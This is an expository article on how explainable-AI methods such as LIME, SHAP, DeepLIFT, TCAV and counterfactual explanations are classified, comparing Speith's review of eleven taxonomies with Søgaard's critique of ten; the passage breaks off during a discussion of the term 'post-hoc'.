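# Taxonomies, thesauri and ontologies for classifying explainable AI methods

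## What it means to classify explanation methods

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for making AI models' behaviour understandable to people. Some methods show which parts of an input mattered for a model's output. Others describe what would have had to be different for the output to change, or replace an opaque model with one simple enough to read. The field began in the 1980s and revived in recent years. Speith (2022) reports in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that the field was producing several hundred publications a year, more than even experienced researchers could follow. To organise the methods, researchers publish classification schemes, which they mostly call taxonomies. Speith knew of six from 2021 alone.

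These schemes often put the same method in different categories. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Suppose a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME makes many copies of the patient's record, each with some of the facts left out, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum of the facts to the results, with copies close to the original counting for more. The weights in this sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, sneezing and headache support the flu prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

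Speith found LIME under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance", depending on the survey. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds a fourth label, using LIME as a prominent example of heatmapping. All four labels are correct. LIME builds a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the original model. The surrogate's weights measure how important each feature (each separate piece of the input) is, and when the input is an image, those weights form a heatmap.

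This is a nuisance, though, for someone who has to pick a method. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, the journal version of the same survey, give choosing the right method as one reason the field needs a taxonomy. For example, a developer at a bank may want to show loan officers which facts about an applicant counted. The developer opens a survey, turns to "feature importance" and compares the methods listed there. One survey includes LIME in that list and another doesn't. A developer who reads both may well conclude that surrogates and feature importance are rival approaches, and that LIME has to be one or the other.

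Whether a scheme can spare its readers this trouble depends on how well it defines its classes, how much of the field they cover, and what kinds of connection between methods it can represent. Types of scheme differ most in the connections they can represent.

### Taxonomy, facet, thesaurus and ontology

A *taxonomy* sorts things into classes and subclasses, usually in a tree. In a taxonomy of animals, for example, mammals and birds come under animals, and dogs and cats come under mammals. The tree has only one relation, "is a kind of", so whatever holds for all mammals also holds for dogs. A tree becomes awkward when the same things can be divided in a second way, such as into domesticated and wild animals. Its author has to split mammals into domesticated and wild ones, then repeat the split for birds and every other branch. A reader who wants a list of all domesticated animals then has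 to search every branch.

*Facets* remove the repetition. A facet, or dimension, is one independent question that a scheme's author asks about every item, such as "What kind of animal is it?" or "Does it live with people?" A dog is classified as "mammal" and "domesticated", and a sparrow as "bird" and "wild". With five kinds of animal and two ways of living, the author defines seven values to cover ten combinations, and can add a third facet without changing the first two.

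Information systems researchers use the word "taxonomy" for this arrangement. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions in which every object has exactly one characteristic per dimension. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) reviewed the rival terms (classification, framework, typology) and judged "taxonomy" to be perhaps the most confused of them, but kept it because it is the most common. XAI authors use it for both trees and sets of facets, so you can't tell from a survey's title which one it contains.

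A *thesaurus*, in the librarian's sense, is a controlled vocabulary in which an editor fixes the terms and links them by a few standard relations. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes SKOS, a format for storing such vocabularies as data. Its *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Primer* (2009) uses animals as its example. *Equivalent* terms name one concept. "Animals" is the preferred label and "creatures" an alternative, so a search for either word leads to the same entry. "Mammals" is *narrower* than "animals", and "animals" is *broader* than "mammals". *Related* concepts belong together although neither is a kind of the other, such as birds and ornithology. Unlike in a strict tree, a concept may have several broader concepts, so "dog" can stand under both "mammals" and "domesticated animals".

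The weak point of a thesaurus is that its editor decides what "broader" means. An editor might list "tails" under "dogs" because a tail is part of a dog. A program that followed the links up from "tails" through "dogs" to "animals" would then classify tails as animals. W3C gives a similar example with wheels, cars and vehicles, and the SKOS standard therefore does not let software chain "broader" links automatically. "Related" is even looser. In W3C's example, four sensible "related" links lead from the Renaissance to cognitive science.

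An *ontology* puts formal statements in the place of these loose links. At its core there is still a hierarchy of concepts, as Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, explain, but other parts surround it:

- *Classes* are the kinds of thing in the domain, such as Dog, Mammal and Person.
- *Instances* are individual members of a class, such as Rex, who is a dog.
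- *Properties* are named relations, such as "has owner", which links Rex to Anna.
- *Constraints*, which logicians write as axioms, limit what can be true. "Mother of" runs one way only, whereas "littermate of" runs both ways.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi illustrate constraints with university staff, where supervision runs one way and collaboration runs both, but dogs do just as well.

Because all of this is logic, a computer can work with it. From "every dog is a mammal" and "Rex is a dog", a program can derive that Rex is a mammal, even if nobody entered that fact. W3C's *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009) gives an example of an ontology which states that nothing is both a dog and a cat. If somebody then enters a "dogcat" as a member of both classes, software can detect the contradiction. An ordinary thesaurus can't be checked this way, because its links are a convenient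 map for finding things, not axioms or facts about the world.

To turn a thesaurus into an ontology, someone has to decide what each link means, and W3C describes this work as intellectually demanding, slow and therefore costly. A simpler scheme can still be a useful step towards an ontology. Nickerson and colleagues give the example of the periodic table, a taxonomy of the elements that later fed into several ontologies of chemistry. They also warn that some authors use "ontology" so broadly that it includes thesauri and taxonomies. This broad use follows from Gruber's much-cited definition of an ontology as an explicit specification of a conceptualization.

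XAI methods are often modified versions of other methods, and these tools differ in whether and how they can record that connection. A tree of methods or a set of facets has no place for it. In a thesaurus, an editor can mark the two methods as related. In an ontology, the editor can create a property called "adapts" to show which method came from which.

### Unambiguousness and completeness

Both of these properties have an exact form. Let *M* be the set of methods that a scheme has to cover and *C* the set of its classes. A scheme in which every method gets a single label is a function from *M* to *C*, which means that it assigns each method in *M* exactly one class. The class definitions produce such a function only if they satisfy two conditions:

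- The classes are *mutually exclusive*: no method in *M* meets the definitions of two classes.
- The classes are *jointly exhaustive*: every method in *M* meets the definition of at least one class.

Together, the conditions place each method in exactly one class. In a tree, they apply among sibling classes, since a dog is also a mammal and an animal.

A scheme is *unambiguous* if its definitions give each method one definite classification. This requires categories that are both mutually exclusive and sharply defined. For example, "large dogs" and "small dogs" are mutually exclusive, but two people can still disagree about which category a spaniel belongs to.

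A scheme is *complete* if every method in its stated domain has a place in it. Leaving out methods outside that domain does not make it incomplete. Any author can make a scheme complete by adding a class called "other", but finding a method there tells a reader almost nothing about it.

Counterfactual explanations show how a taxonomy of XAI methods can be incomplete. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people affected by an automated decision what would have changed it. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. Ideally, a *counterfactual explanation* names the smallest change that would alter the outcome, though the applicant may find a choice of several changes more useful. Wachter and colleagues observed that their proposal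 lay outside existing taxonomies, because "explanation" had typically meant an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal state or logic. A counterfactual instead describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, so a taxonomy that covers only ways of conveying internal state or logic has no class for it.

A faceted scheme with *n* facets consists of *n* functions, one per facet. Facet *i* has a set of allowed values *V<sub>i</sub>*, and its function *f<sub>i</sub>* gives each method one value from that set. The full classification of a method *m* is the list *f*<sub>1</sub>(*m*), *f*<sub>2</sub>(*m*), ..., *f<sub>n</sub>*(*m*). The two conditions apply to the values within each facet, so a method can still have many values across facets.

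Some questions, however, have more than one true answer. If asked what dogs eat, "meat and plants" is a determinate answer. A scheme's designer can allow for such cases by letting a facet return a set of values. The scheme stays unambiguous as long as the designer declares this openly and the definitions settle exactly which values go into the set. Speith does this for LIME, in a facet for a method's result that permits more than one choice, because LIME produces a surrogate model and the surrogate shows the importance of features.

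Two schemes can each be unambiguous and still disagree, as a butcher and a zoologist divide up the same animals differently, so LIME's different labels don't prove that the schemes are ambiguous. In some cases, though, disagreement prevents translation between schemes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, compares its own taxonomy with an earlier one of methods for deep networks. The survey separates some methods into two classes because they explain two different types of neural network, while the earlier scheme puts them in one class. Other methods share a class in the survey but fall into two classes in the earlier scheme. Neither scheme is therefore just a finer version of the other, and no table that matches class to class can convert either one into the other.

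Ambiguity proper is a fault within a single scheme, and Speith finds that too. Authors often present their classes as mutually exclusive when they aren't, and in one common tree layout LIME plausibly fits all four sibling classes on the lowest level. How much this matters is open to argument. Speith mainly asks authors to acknowledge the overlaps, arguing that the field is too broad for a single practical taxonomy to cover. On this view, discrepancies defeat the purpose of a taxonomy only if it is meant strictly, for instance as an ontology. That seems right for human readers, who can look under two headings, but a program that filters methods by class can't. If the ontology behind it declares the classes disjoint, placing LIME in more than one of them creates a contradiction.

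Authors could at least say which standard they are aiming for, but many don't, in XAI and in other fields. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers report the taxonomies they build. Only 48% of the papers made clear whether the characteristics were mutually exclusive, and only 37% whether they were collectively exhaustive.

### Five more explanation methods

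Besides LIME and counterfactual explanations, five methods appear often in XAI taxonomies. Four of them score every input feature for its contribution to one output, but they calculate the scores differently.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP takes the difference between a model's actual output and the output expected without knowing any of the features, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

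*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for explaining the outputs of deep neural networks. The user picks a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image. The method then scores each input value by adding up gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input value) along a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property "completeness", which is unrelated to the completeness of a classification scheme.

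DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), described by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also needs a neutral reference input. It compares each neuron's response to the real input with its response to the reference, and passes the differences back through the network in a single sweep. A feature can therefore receive credit even where the gradient is zero, for example when two inputs have already pushed the output to its maximum and a small change in either has no effect.

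Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as an amount of "relevance" and redistributes it backward, layer by layer, to the pixels, keeping the total the same at every layer. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) define LRP by this sort of constraint and stress that the definition is not an algorithm, so different algorithms with different results can all count as LRP.

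The fifth method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), works with concepts that people choose. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses TCAV to measure how much stripes matter when an image model recognises zebras. The user supplies pictures of striped things and random pictures, and a simple classifier finds the direction inside the network that separates the two groups. TCAV then reports the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score.

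### The three common distinctions

Speith found only three distinctions that published XAI taxonomies generally share. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, still introduces the field with the same three.

*Local* methods explain a single output, and *global* methods explain the whole model. *Ante-hoc* explainability, which many authors call "intrinsic", means that the model is understandable by design, as a small decision tree is. *Post-hoc* methods explain a model after its training. *Model-agnostic* methods work on any model, while *model-specific* ones work only on certain kinds. All seven methods are post-hoc. On the other two distinctions, judging by the papers that introduced them, they come out like this:

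| Method | What one explanation covers | Models it works on |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | One output | Any |
| SHAP | One output | Any, or one type, depending on the version |
| Integrated gradients | One output | Deep networks with usable gradients |
| DeepLIFT | One output | Neural networks |
| LRP | One output | Classifiers that divide into layers |
| TCAV | All inputs of one class | Neural networks |
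| Counterfactual explanations | One output | Any |

TCAV is one of the awkward entries in the table. Kim and colleagues call it global because its result holds for zebra pictures in general, not just for one of them. But a statement about zebras does not explain the whole model, which also has to recognise fire engines and dogsleds. If "global" means "the whole model", TCAV is neither local nor global, so the two values are not exhaustive. An XAI taxonomy by Sokol and Flach, which Speith reviewed, has a middle value, "cohort", for explanations that cover a group of cases, and TCAV would fit there.

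A different problem with ante-hoc and post-hoc is that the boundary between them is vague. The usual examples of ante-hoc models are decision trees, linear regression and systems of rules. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, denies that any of these is intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Speith likewise adds the condition that such models must not be too large, and notes that beyond some size they may need post-hoc methods themselves, but nobody has fixed that size. Lipton treats the divide between transparent models and post-hoc explanation as useful for organising the subject but not absolute. The two terms also apply to different sorts of thing, since "ante-hoc" describes a model and "post-hoc" describes a procedure applied to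 one, yet some schemes offer them as two values of one facet.

The third distinction depends on the second. Speith points out that applicability only makes sense for post-hoc methods. A decision tree that serves as its own explanation does not explain other models, so it cannot be classified by which models it applies to. A faceted scheme that covers both post-hoc methods and self-explanatory models therefore needs a "not applicable" value for its applicability facet to be complete.

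Even for post-hoc methods, two values, model-agnostic and model-specific, are too few. LRP doesn't work on every model, but it isn't limited to neural networks either. Bach and colleagues apply it to an older kind of image classifier that counts visual features, because the classifier's computation can be broken down into layers too. Sokol and Flach also include a middle value here, "model class-specific".

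SHAP is a harder case because a middle value will not help. Lundberg and Lee present Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, alongside faster versions for particular types of model, such as Deep SHAP for deep networks. A careful reader can therefore classify "SHAP" as either "agnostic" or "specific". LIME has the same problem on the local and global facet, since Ribeiro and colleagues also offer SP-LIME, which picks out a small set of representative explanations to give a view of the whole model. In both cases the definitions of the values are fine, and the problem is in *M*, the list of things to classify. If *M* lists Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP, LIME and SP-LIME separately, each has a clear classification.

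## Eleven taxonomies compared: the same method under different headings

The review in which Speith found LIME under three different labels compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that each propose or discuss a taxonomy of XAI methods. Speith picked papers he considered representative and says the review is not systematic, so its counts don't show how common each kind of taxonomy is. The review is useful because it sets the classifications side by side, which lets a reader check whether two groups of authors really disagree about a method or only seem to.

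### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith divides the papers by what their authors use to form classes.

One paper, Samek and Müller's *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), sorts methods mainly by *functioning*, meaning how a method gets information out of a model. It has four classes. Surrogate methods fit a simple model around one input. Local-perturbation methods test how the output responds to small changes. Propagation methods use the model's internal structure to trace an output back to the input. Meta-explanations look for patterns across many cases. One such method clustered the heatmaps for pictures that a model had recognised as horses, and found that the model used four strategies, two of which relied on a copyright tag in the picture. Speith recommends this kind of taxonomy to people who want to develop new methods, because it shows them which working principles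 exist.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) classifies methods mainly by *result*, meaning what the user receives. For complex models, it distinguishes methods that score features from methods that present examples. Speith adds surrogate models as a third kind of result. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, two neural networks predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Both were right about 87% of the time, but DeepLIFT scores showed that one network gave age and gender almost no weight while the other gave them more. A regulator who wants to know this needs feature scores, and may not care how the method calculated them. Speith therefore recommends result-based taxonomies to people choosing a method for an application.

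Five of the papers use *conceptual dimensions*, which are facets. The core dimensions are the three common distinctions, and authors add others. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, focus on whether an explanation consists of numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. Sokol and Flach list more than thirty attributes. Speith thinks dimensions suit people who want an overview of the field, including those from other disciplines, since anyone can add a dimension without changing the others.

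The last four papers present *mixed* taxonomies. The upper levels of each tree separate ante-hoc from post-hoc and model-agnostic from model-specific methods. The lowest level contains classes of several different sorts, usually including simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) both use this structure. Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they bring the main distinctions together and cover many methods.

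These recommendations are Speith's own judgements, which he did not test on readers. The last one is also hard to reconcile with his later description of features of the mixed taxonomies as "highly misleading". If those features are misleading, newcomers are the least able to cope with them.

### Where five methods end up

The following table gives the classifications that Speith collected for five methods. It includes one of the mixed taxonomies, from a 2021 review by Angelov and colleagues. A dash means that Speith lists no classification.

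| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogates | Mixed format |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local | Example-based | – | – |
| TCAV | Concept models | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Leveraging structure | Visual |
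| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Local perturbations | Visual |

For counterfactual explanations and TCAV, no two columns agree. Two cells can differ because the authors use different words for the same class, answer different questions, or contradict each other, and only a contradiction means that someone must be wrong.

### Different names for one class

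Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, and Samek and Müller label LIME differently, but they all mean that it fits a simple model to imitate a complex one. Some call this a surrogate and others call it simplification. Similarly, "feature relevance" and "feature importance" both mean scoring features.

Speith thinks competent English speakers will recognize that "relevance" and "importance" mean the same thing, but worries about "simplification", which a reader could easily take to mean simplifying the original model, for instance by altering a neural network's layers. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put such changes in a separate class, "architecture modification".

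A list of synonyms would remove much of this confusion, but its editor would have to read the definitions first. For example, "surrogate" and "simplification" both cover LIME, but they are not equivalent. Samek and Müller describe surrogates as *local* approximations, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use simplification for any technique that builds a whole new system from the trained model. A small decision tree trained to imitate an entire random forest, which is a model that combines many trees, is therefore a simplification but not a local surrogate.

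Similar names can also stand for different classes. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) groups LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations as "instance-based" methods in a passage about explaining individual predictions, so the term there means roughly "local". McDermid and colleagues use "example-based" for methods that explain a model by showing particular inputs, which excludes LIME.

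### Classes that answer different questions

LIME can be labelled both "feature importance" and "surrogate" without contradiction because the labels describe different aspects of the method, just as a dog can be both a mammal and a pet.

The trouble starts when an author puts such classes side by side in a tree, because readers take siblings to be alternatives. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues name six families of post-hoc explanation: text, visual, local, by example, by simplification and by feature relevance. The last level of the mixed taxonomies usually has four of these, and each of the four answers its own yes-or-no question:

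- *Simplification*: does the method build a simpler model?
- *Feature relevance*: does it score the input features?
- *Visual explanation*: does it present its result as a picture?
- *Local explanation*: does it explain only part of the model's behaviour, such as one output?

LIME's explanation of an image belongs to all four classes, and integrated gradients belongs to every class except simplification. The bank's counterfactual explanation, which tells an applicant what income would have been enough, is only local. TCAV scores a concept such as "striped" rather than an input feature, so on a strict reading it falls outside the feature-relevance class, and the other three classes fit no better. As siblings in a tree, the four classes are therefore neither mutually exclusive nor clearly exhaustive. Treating them as four separate yes-or-no facets would avoid both problems and allow up to sixteen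 combinations, where the tree has four places.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that LIME belongs under both simplification and local explanations, and that almost all model-agnostic visualisation methods work together with feature-relevance methods. Speith singles out Minh and colleagues, who propose another mixed taxonomy, for admitting that a method can belong to several classes, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit this too, at least for LIME.

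Their first criterion for dividing post-hoc techniques is the intention of the technique's author, so a method that fits four classes may end up in one because of how its author presented it. Belle and Papantonis, for example, explain that SHAP builds a linear model around an input and reads the model's coefficients as the importance of the features, an idea they call similar to LIME. Yet they classify LIME by the model it builds, under simplification, and SHAP by what a user reads from its model, under feature relevance.

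Listing LIME under "simplification" can mislead a data scientist who relies on the class name. To explain an opaque model, Belle and Papantonis suggest first using a feature-relevance method to estimate each feature's influence on one output, then possibly a simplification method to see whether the same features matter globally. If the data scientist picks LIME from the simplification methods in their comparison table, the second step would fail without any sign of a problem, because LIME explains only single outputs. The text of their paper does say that LIME works locally, but this isn't clear from the class name.

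*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), which is not among Speith's eleven papers, avoids this problem by having separate classes for global and local surrogates. LIME is in the local class, and the label is accurate because it specifies both the method's type and its scope. However, this approach requires a new class for every combination of type and scope, which is the repetition that facets are meant to remove.

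### Fewer real conflicts than the table suggests

Two authors really disagree only if they give incompatible answers to the same question. Speith's best candidate for such a disagreement is the classification of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. According to his table, McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure. Speith concludes that the two classifications are the reverse of each other.

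The original papers do not support this. McDermid and colleagues describe DeepLIFT directly after integrated gradients, in their account of gradient-based methods, and add that it approximates integrated gradients well in most situations. They never call it perturbation-based. Samek and Müller's label for integrated gradients is also compatible with "gradient-based", because their class of local perturbations expressly includes methods that use gradients. This is reasonable, since a gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input.

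The remaining difference is in grouping. McDermid and colleagues discuss DeepLIFT and integrated gradients together, while Samek and Müller separate them. Either choice is defensible, because DeepLIFT does not strictly use gradients but serves the same purpose and often gives similar scores. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) divides local post-hoc methods into two groups, with surrogates and perturbation analysis in one, and gradient-based and modified backpropagation methods in the other. (Backpropagation is the procedure for passing quantities backward through a network.) This scheme would put DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in the same group, and LIME with the perturbation methods.

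Some of the confusion arises because definitions change when one paper borrows them from another. Speith takes "leveraging structure" from Samek and Müller and says that examining gradients is a popular way to do it, but Samek and Müller had put gradients in a different class. By Speith's description, integrated gradients would count as leveraging structure, yet his own table lists it under local perturbations.

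The meaning of "meta-explanation" has changed too. Speith defines it as working on explanations that other methods have produced, not on the model directly, which fits the clustering of heatmaps. Samek and Müller also use the term for methods that explain what a network has learned in terms of human concepts, so they include TCAV. But TCAV gets its results from the network itself. Someone could argue that it fits Speith's definition because it combines results from many pictures, but it doesn't need another explanation method to supply them. Anyone who copied the label from the table and the definition from Speith's text would probably misclassify TCAV.

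Some classifications do conflict. Belle and Papantonis mark counterfactual explanations as "local" in their comparison table but discuss them under simplification. They put a closely related method for random forests, which also searches for a similar input with a different outcome, under feature relevance. "Local" is correct, and McDermid and colleagues' label "example-based" is compatible with it. "Simplification" is wrong by Belle and Papantonis's own account, in which simplification methods build simple models as proxies for opaque ones. A counterfactual explanation, such as telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, doesn't involve a second model.

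The other conflict is over where visual and local explanations belong. Speith reports that Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis, allow them only among model-agnostic methods. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and Minh and colleagues, allow them among model-specific methods too. Integrated gradients is a counterexample to the narrower view. It works only on networks with usable gradients, it explains one output at a time, and its scores for an image make a heatmap.

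Many of the differences in the table are in wording or viewpoint, a few are mistakes, and one apparent reversal disappears on inspection. The XAI taxonomies therefore conflict less than the table suggests, but a reader cannot tell from the labels alone why two of them differ.

### Speith's three remedies

Speith's first proposal is a combined taxonomy that adds functioning, result and output format to the facets of the conceptual approach. A taxonomy with only functioning or only result would lose information, because perturbing an input can lead to scores or to a surrogate, and a method can also build a surrogate from the model's internal structure.

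Many of the facets allow several values. LIME's entry, put together from the classifications above, would look like this:

| Facet | LIME |
|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc |
| Applicability | Model-agnostic |
| Scope | Local |
| Functioning | Perturbations |
| Result | Surrogate model, feature relevance |
| Output format | Mixed |

Labels that seemed to conflict across separate surveys now appear together in one entry without contradiction. This works very well for classes that answer different questions, and agreeing on one set of terms would resolve synonyms too.

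Allowing several values helps less with real conflicts, because Speith gives no rule for when a method should get a second value. He gives LIME two results but counterfactual explanations only one, feature relevance. McDermid and colleagues call counterfactual explanations example-based, and the imaginary applicant with a higher income is surely an example. Feature relevance less clearly belongs in the entry, since the bank's explanation gives the amount one fact would have to change, not a score for how much each fact mattered. Two careful people could fill in this facet differently, so it is ambiguous even though it allows several values.

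Speith concedes part of this. He says that "functioning" is difficult to describe precisely, and that a meta-explanation could be seen as a product rather than a way of functioning. He also notices that putting both counterfactual explanations and TCAV under feature relevance hides a difference, since counterfactual explanations deal with features already in the input and TCAV deals with concepts that a user defines. He proposes adding subcategories for the type of feature, which would separate the two methods but would not settle whether counterfactual explanations belong under feature relevance.

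The second proposal is a database of methods that anyone can search and sort by these facets. Speith argues that a taxonomy remains theoretical until somebody uses it to classify actual methods, and that each method added makes it more useful. The bank developer who wanted to show loan officers which facts about an applicant counted could search for local, model-agnostic methods whose result includes feature relevance, and would find both LIME and Kernel SHAP. This is probably the most useful of the three ideas, because a method can appear in every list where it belongs. But it requires curators to classify methods consistently. If one records counterfactual explanations as examples and another records them as feature relevance, a search will miss some of the methods it should find, and the user will have no way to tell.

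The third proposal is a decision tree for choosing a method. Its first question might be whether the AI system already exists (post-hoc) or is about to be designed (ante-hoc). Later questions would be about functioning or results. Arya and colleagues had already built a taxonomy from similar questions, but they wanted each question to appear only once. Speith lets questions recur, so that different routes can lead to the same method. LIME, for example, suits both someone who wants a simple model and someone who wants scores.

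Speith also suggests separate trees for different fields. Where lives are at stake, a tree might leave out post-hoc methods, in line with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that such decisions call for models that are understandable by design. A decision tree is easier to use than a database because users don't have to know the facets. But they can only follow the routes that its author thought of, and the order of the questions may not match their priorities. The tree works best as a guide to the database, and Speith describes it as a bridge between the taxonomy and the database.

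Parts of this programme have since been developed. iSeeOnto, for example, is an ontology that people use to recommend explanation methods, which comes close to joining the database to the decision tree. The older classes are still in use. *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a paper about teaching the subject, presents students with text, visual, example-based, simplification and feature-relevance explanations, nearly the same families that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed.

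### How much disagreement pluralism excuses

Speith appeals to *explanatory pluralism*, a position in the philosophy of science, to answer the possible objection that eleven taxonomies with different classes amount to a failure, whatever anyone builds on them. Pluralists hold that one phenomenon can have several legitimate explanations, which serve different purposes and need not reduce to a single best one. For example, a doctor may explain a patient's lung cancer by smoking and a biologist may explain it by mutations in the cells, and both explanations are legitimate. By analogy, a developer of XAI methods and an AI regulator can classify the same methods differently, and both can be right.

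The analogy of the doctor and the biologist holds for differences in viewpoint, and it is a good reason not to expect a single tree to suit everybody. But it does not justify taxonomies that leave local explanations out of the model-specific branch. The doctor and the biologist can both be right because their explanations are compatible, whereas a taxonomy in which no model-specific method is local is incompatible with integrated gradients being both, whatever purpose the taxonomy serves.

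## Søgaard's audit of ten taxonomies and his two-dimensional replacement

Søgaard (2022), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, checks ten XAI taxonomies for internal faults and concludes that each is redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Pluralism can justify differences between taxonomies, but not contradictions within one. Søgaard proposes a replacement with only two facets. Speith, also in 2022, found some of the same overlaps but kept the existing facets and added more.

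Søgaard wants a taxonomy to help people find methods, but he also thinks XAI researchers could use it to ask where methods may be missing, as biologists do with species. If every method in one class has a property that no method in another class has, a researcher can ask whether this difference is necessary or whether someone could design an exception. This only works if it is clear which methods belong to which class.

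### Redundancy, incompleteness and inconsistency

A taxonomy is *redundant* if the answer to one of its questions follows from the answer to another. In a 2019 taxonomy, Carvalho and colleagues ask whether a method is intrinsic or post-hoc, and also whether it is pre-model, in-model or post-model. "In-model" means intrinsic, and "post-model" means post-hoc. The only new category is "pre-model", which covers analysis of the data before training. Søgaard objects that such an analysis does not explain a model, so the other facets do not apply to it.

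Some of his other charges of redundancy are weaker. For example, Das and colleagues (2020) classify every gradient-based method as post-hoc. Søgaard counts this as a redundancy, but he admits that a method outside their survey might be gradient-based without being post-hoc. Even if every gradient-based method is post-hoc, whether a method is gradient-based and whether it is post-hoc are still different questions. An empty cell in the taxonomy is also useful to researchers looking for missing kinds of method.

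His example of *incompleteness* is a taxonomy by Atanasova and colleagues (2020) that has no class for attention roll-out. Its three classes are gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based methods. Many language models use attention weights, which control how much each word's representation draws on the other words. Attention roll-out combines these weights across the network's layers to estimate how much each input word contributed, without needing gradients, altered inputs or a simpler model.

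This is a fault only if Atanasova and colleagues meant to cover all explanation methods. Søgaard is less convincing when he calls *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) incomplete because it leaves out many global methods. Of the survey's 50 papers, 46 are about local explanations. But its taxonomy has two classes for global methods, so leaving many of them out doesn't make the taxonomy incomplete.

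*Inconsistency* is his broadest charge, and it usually means that an author has mixed several criteria in one list. Kotonya and Toni (2020) divide explanations into attention-based explanations, rule discovery and summarisation. "Attention-based" describes the part of the model that a method examines, while the other two classes describe the form of the explanation. A method that derives rules from attention weights therefore belongs to two classes. The lowest level of the mixed taxonomies contains the same mistake.

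Søgaard also considers the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods inconsistent, because it can change over time. A method may work on every model known today but fail on one invented next year, so its label would have to change even though the method hadn't. Ribeiro and colleagues' definition offers a fairly simple solution, since it calls an explainer model-agnostic if it treats the original model as a black box. Whether it does so depends on the method, not on which models exist.

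Finally, Søgaard compares the taxonomies with one another. Six methods appear in more than one of them, and the authors classify four of the six differently: LIME, LRP, TCAV and influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training examples. They agree on the other two, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps for image networks. Six methods are too few to show how often taxonomies disagree in general, and not every difference is an error. For instance, Das and colleagues classify LIME as both local and global, while the others call it local. Both labels have some basis because "LIME" can include SP-LIME.

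### The case against "post-hoc"

Most of the ten taxonomies distinguish intrinsic from post-hoc methods, and Søgaard thinks they should not. His first reason is that "post-hoc" has two meanings. For local methods, it means *after inference*, once the model has made the prediction to be explained. For global methods, it means *after training*, when something else is trained to interpret the finished model. He therefore considers it inconsistent for a taxonomy to combine the intrinsic/post-hoc distinction with the local/global one.

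"Inconsistent" seems too strong, because a word's criteria can vary with what it describes without making the word contradictory. For example, a dog is old at twelve and a tortoise at a hundred. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* defines a local post-hoc method as one that performs additional operations after the model has made a prediction, and a global post-hoc method as one that performs additional operations to explain the model's reasoning as a whole. Both definitions rely on additional operations, so an author could define "post-hoc" by that alone.

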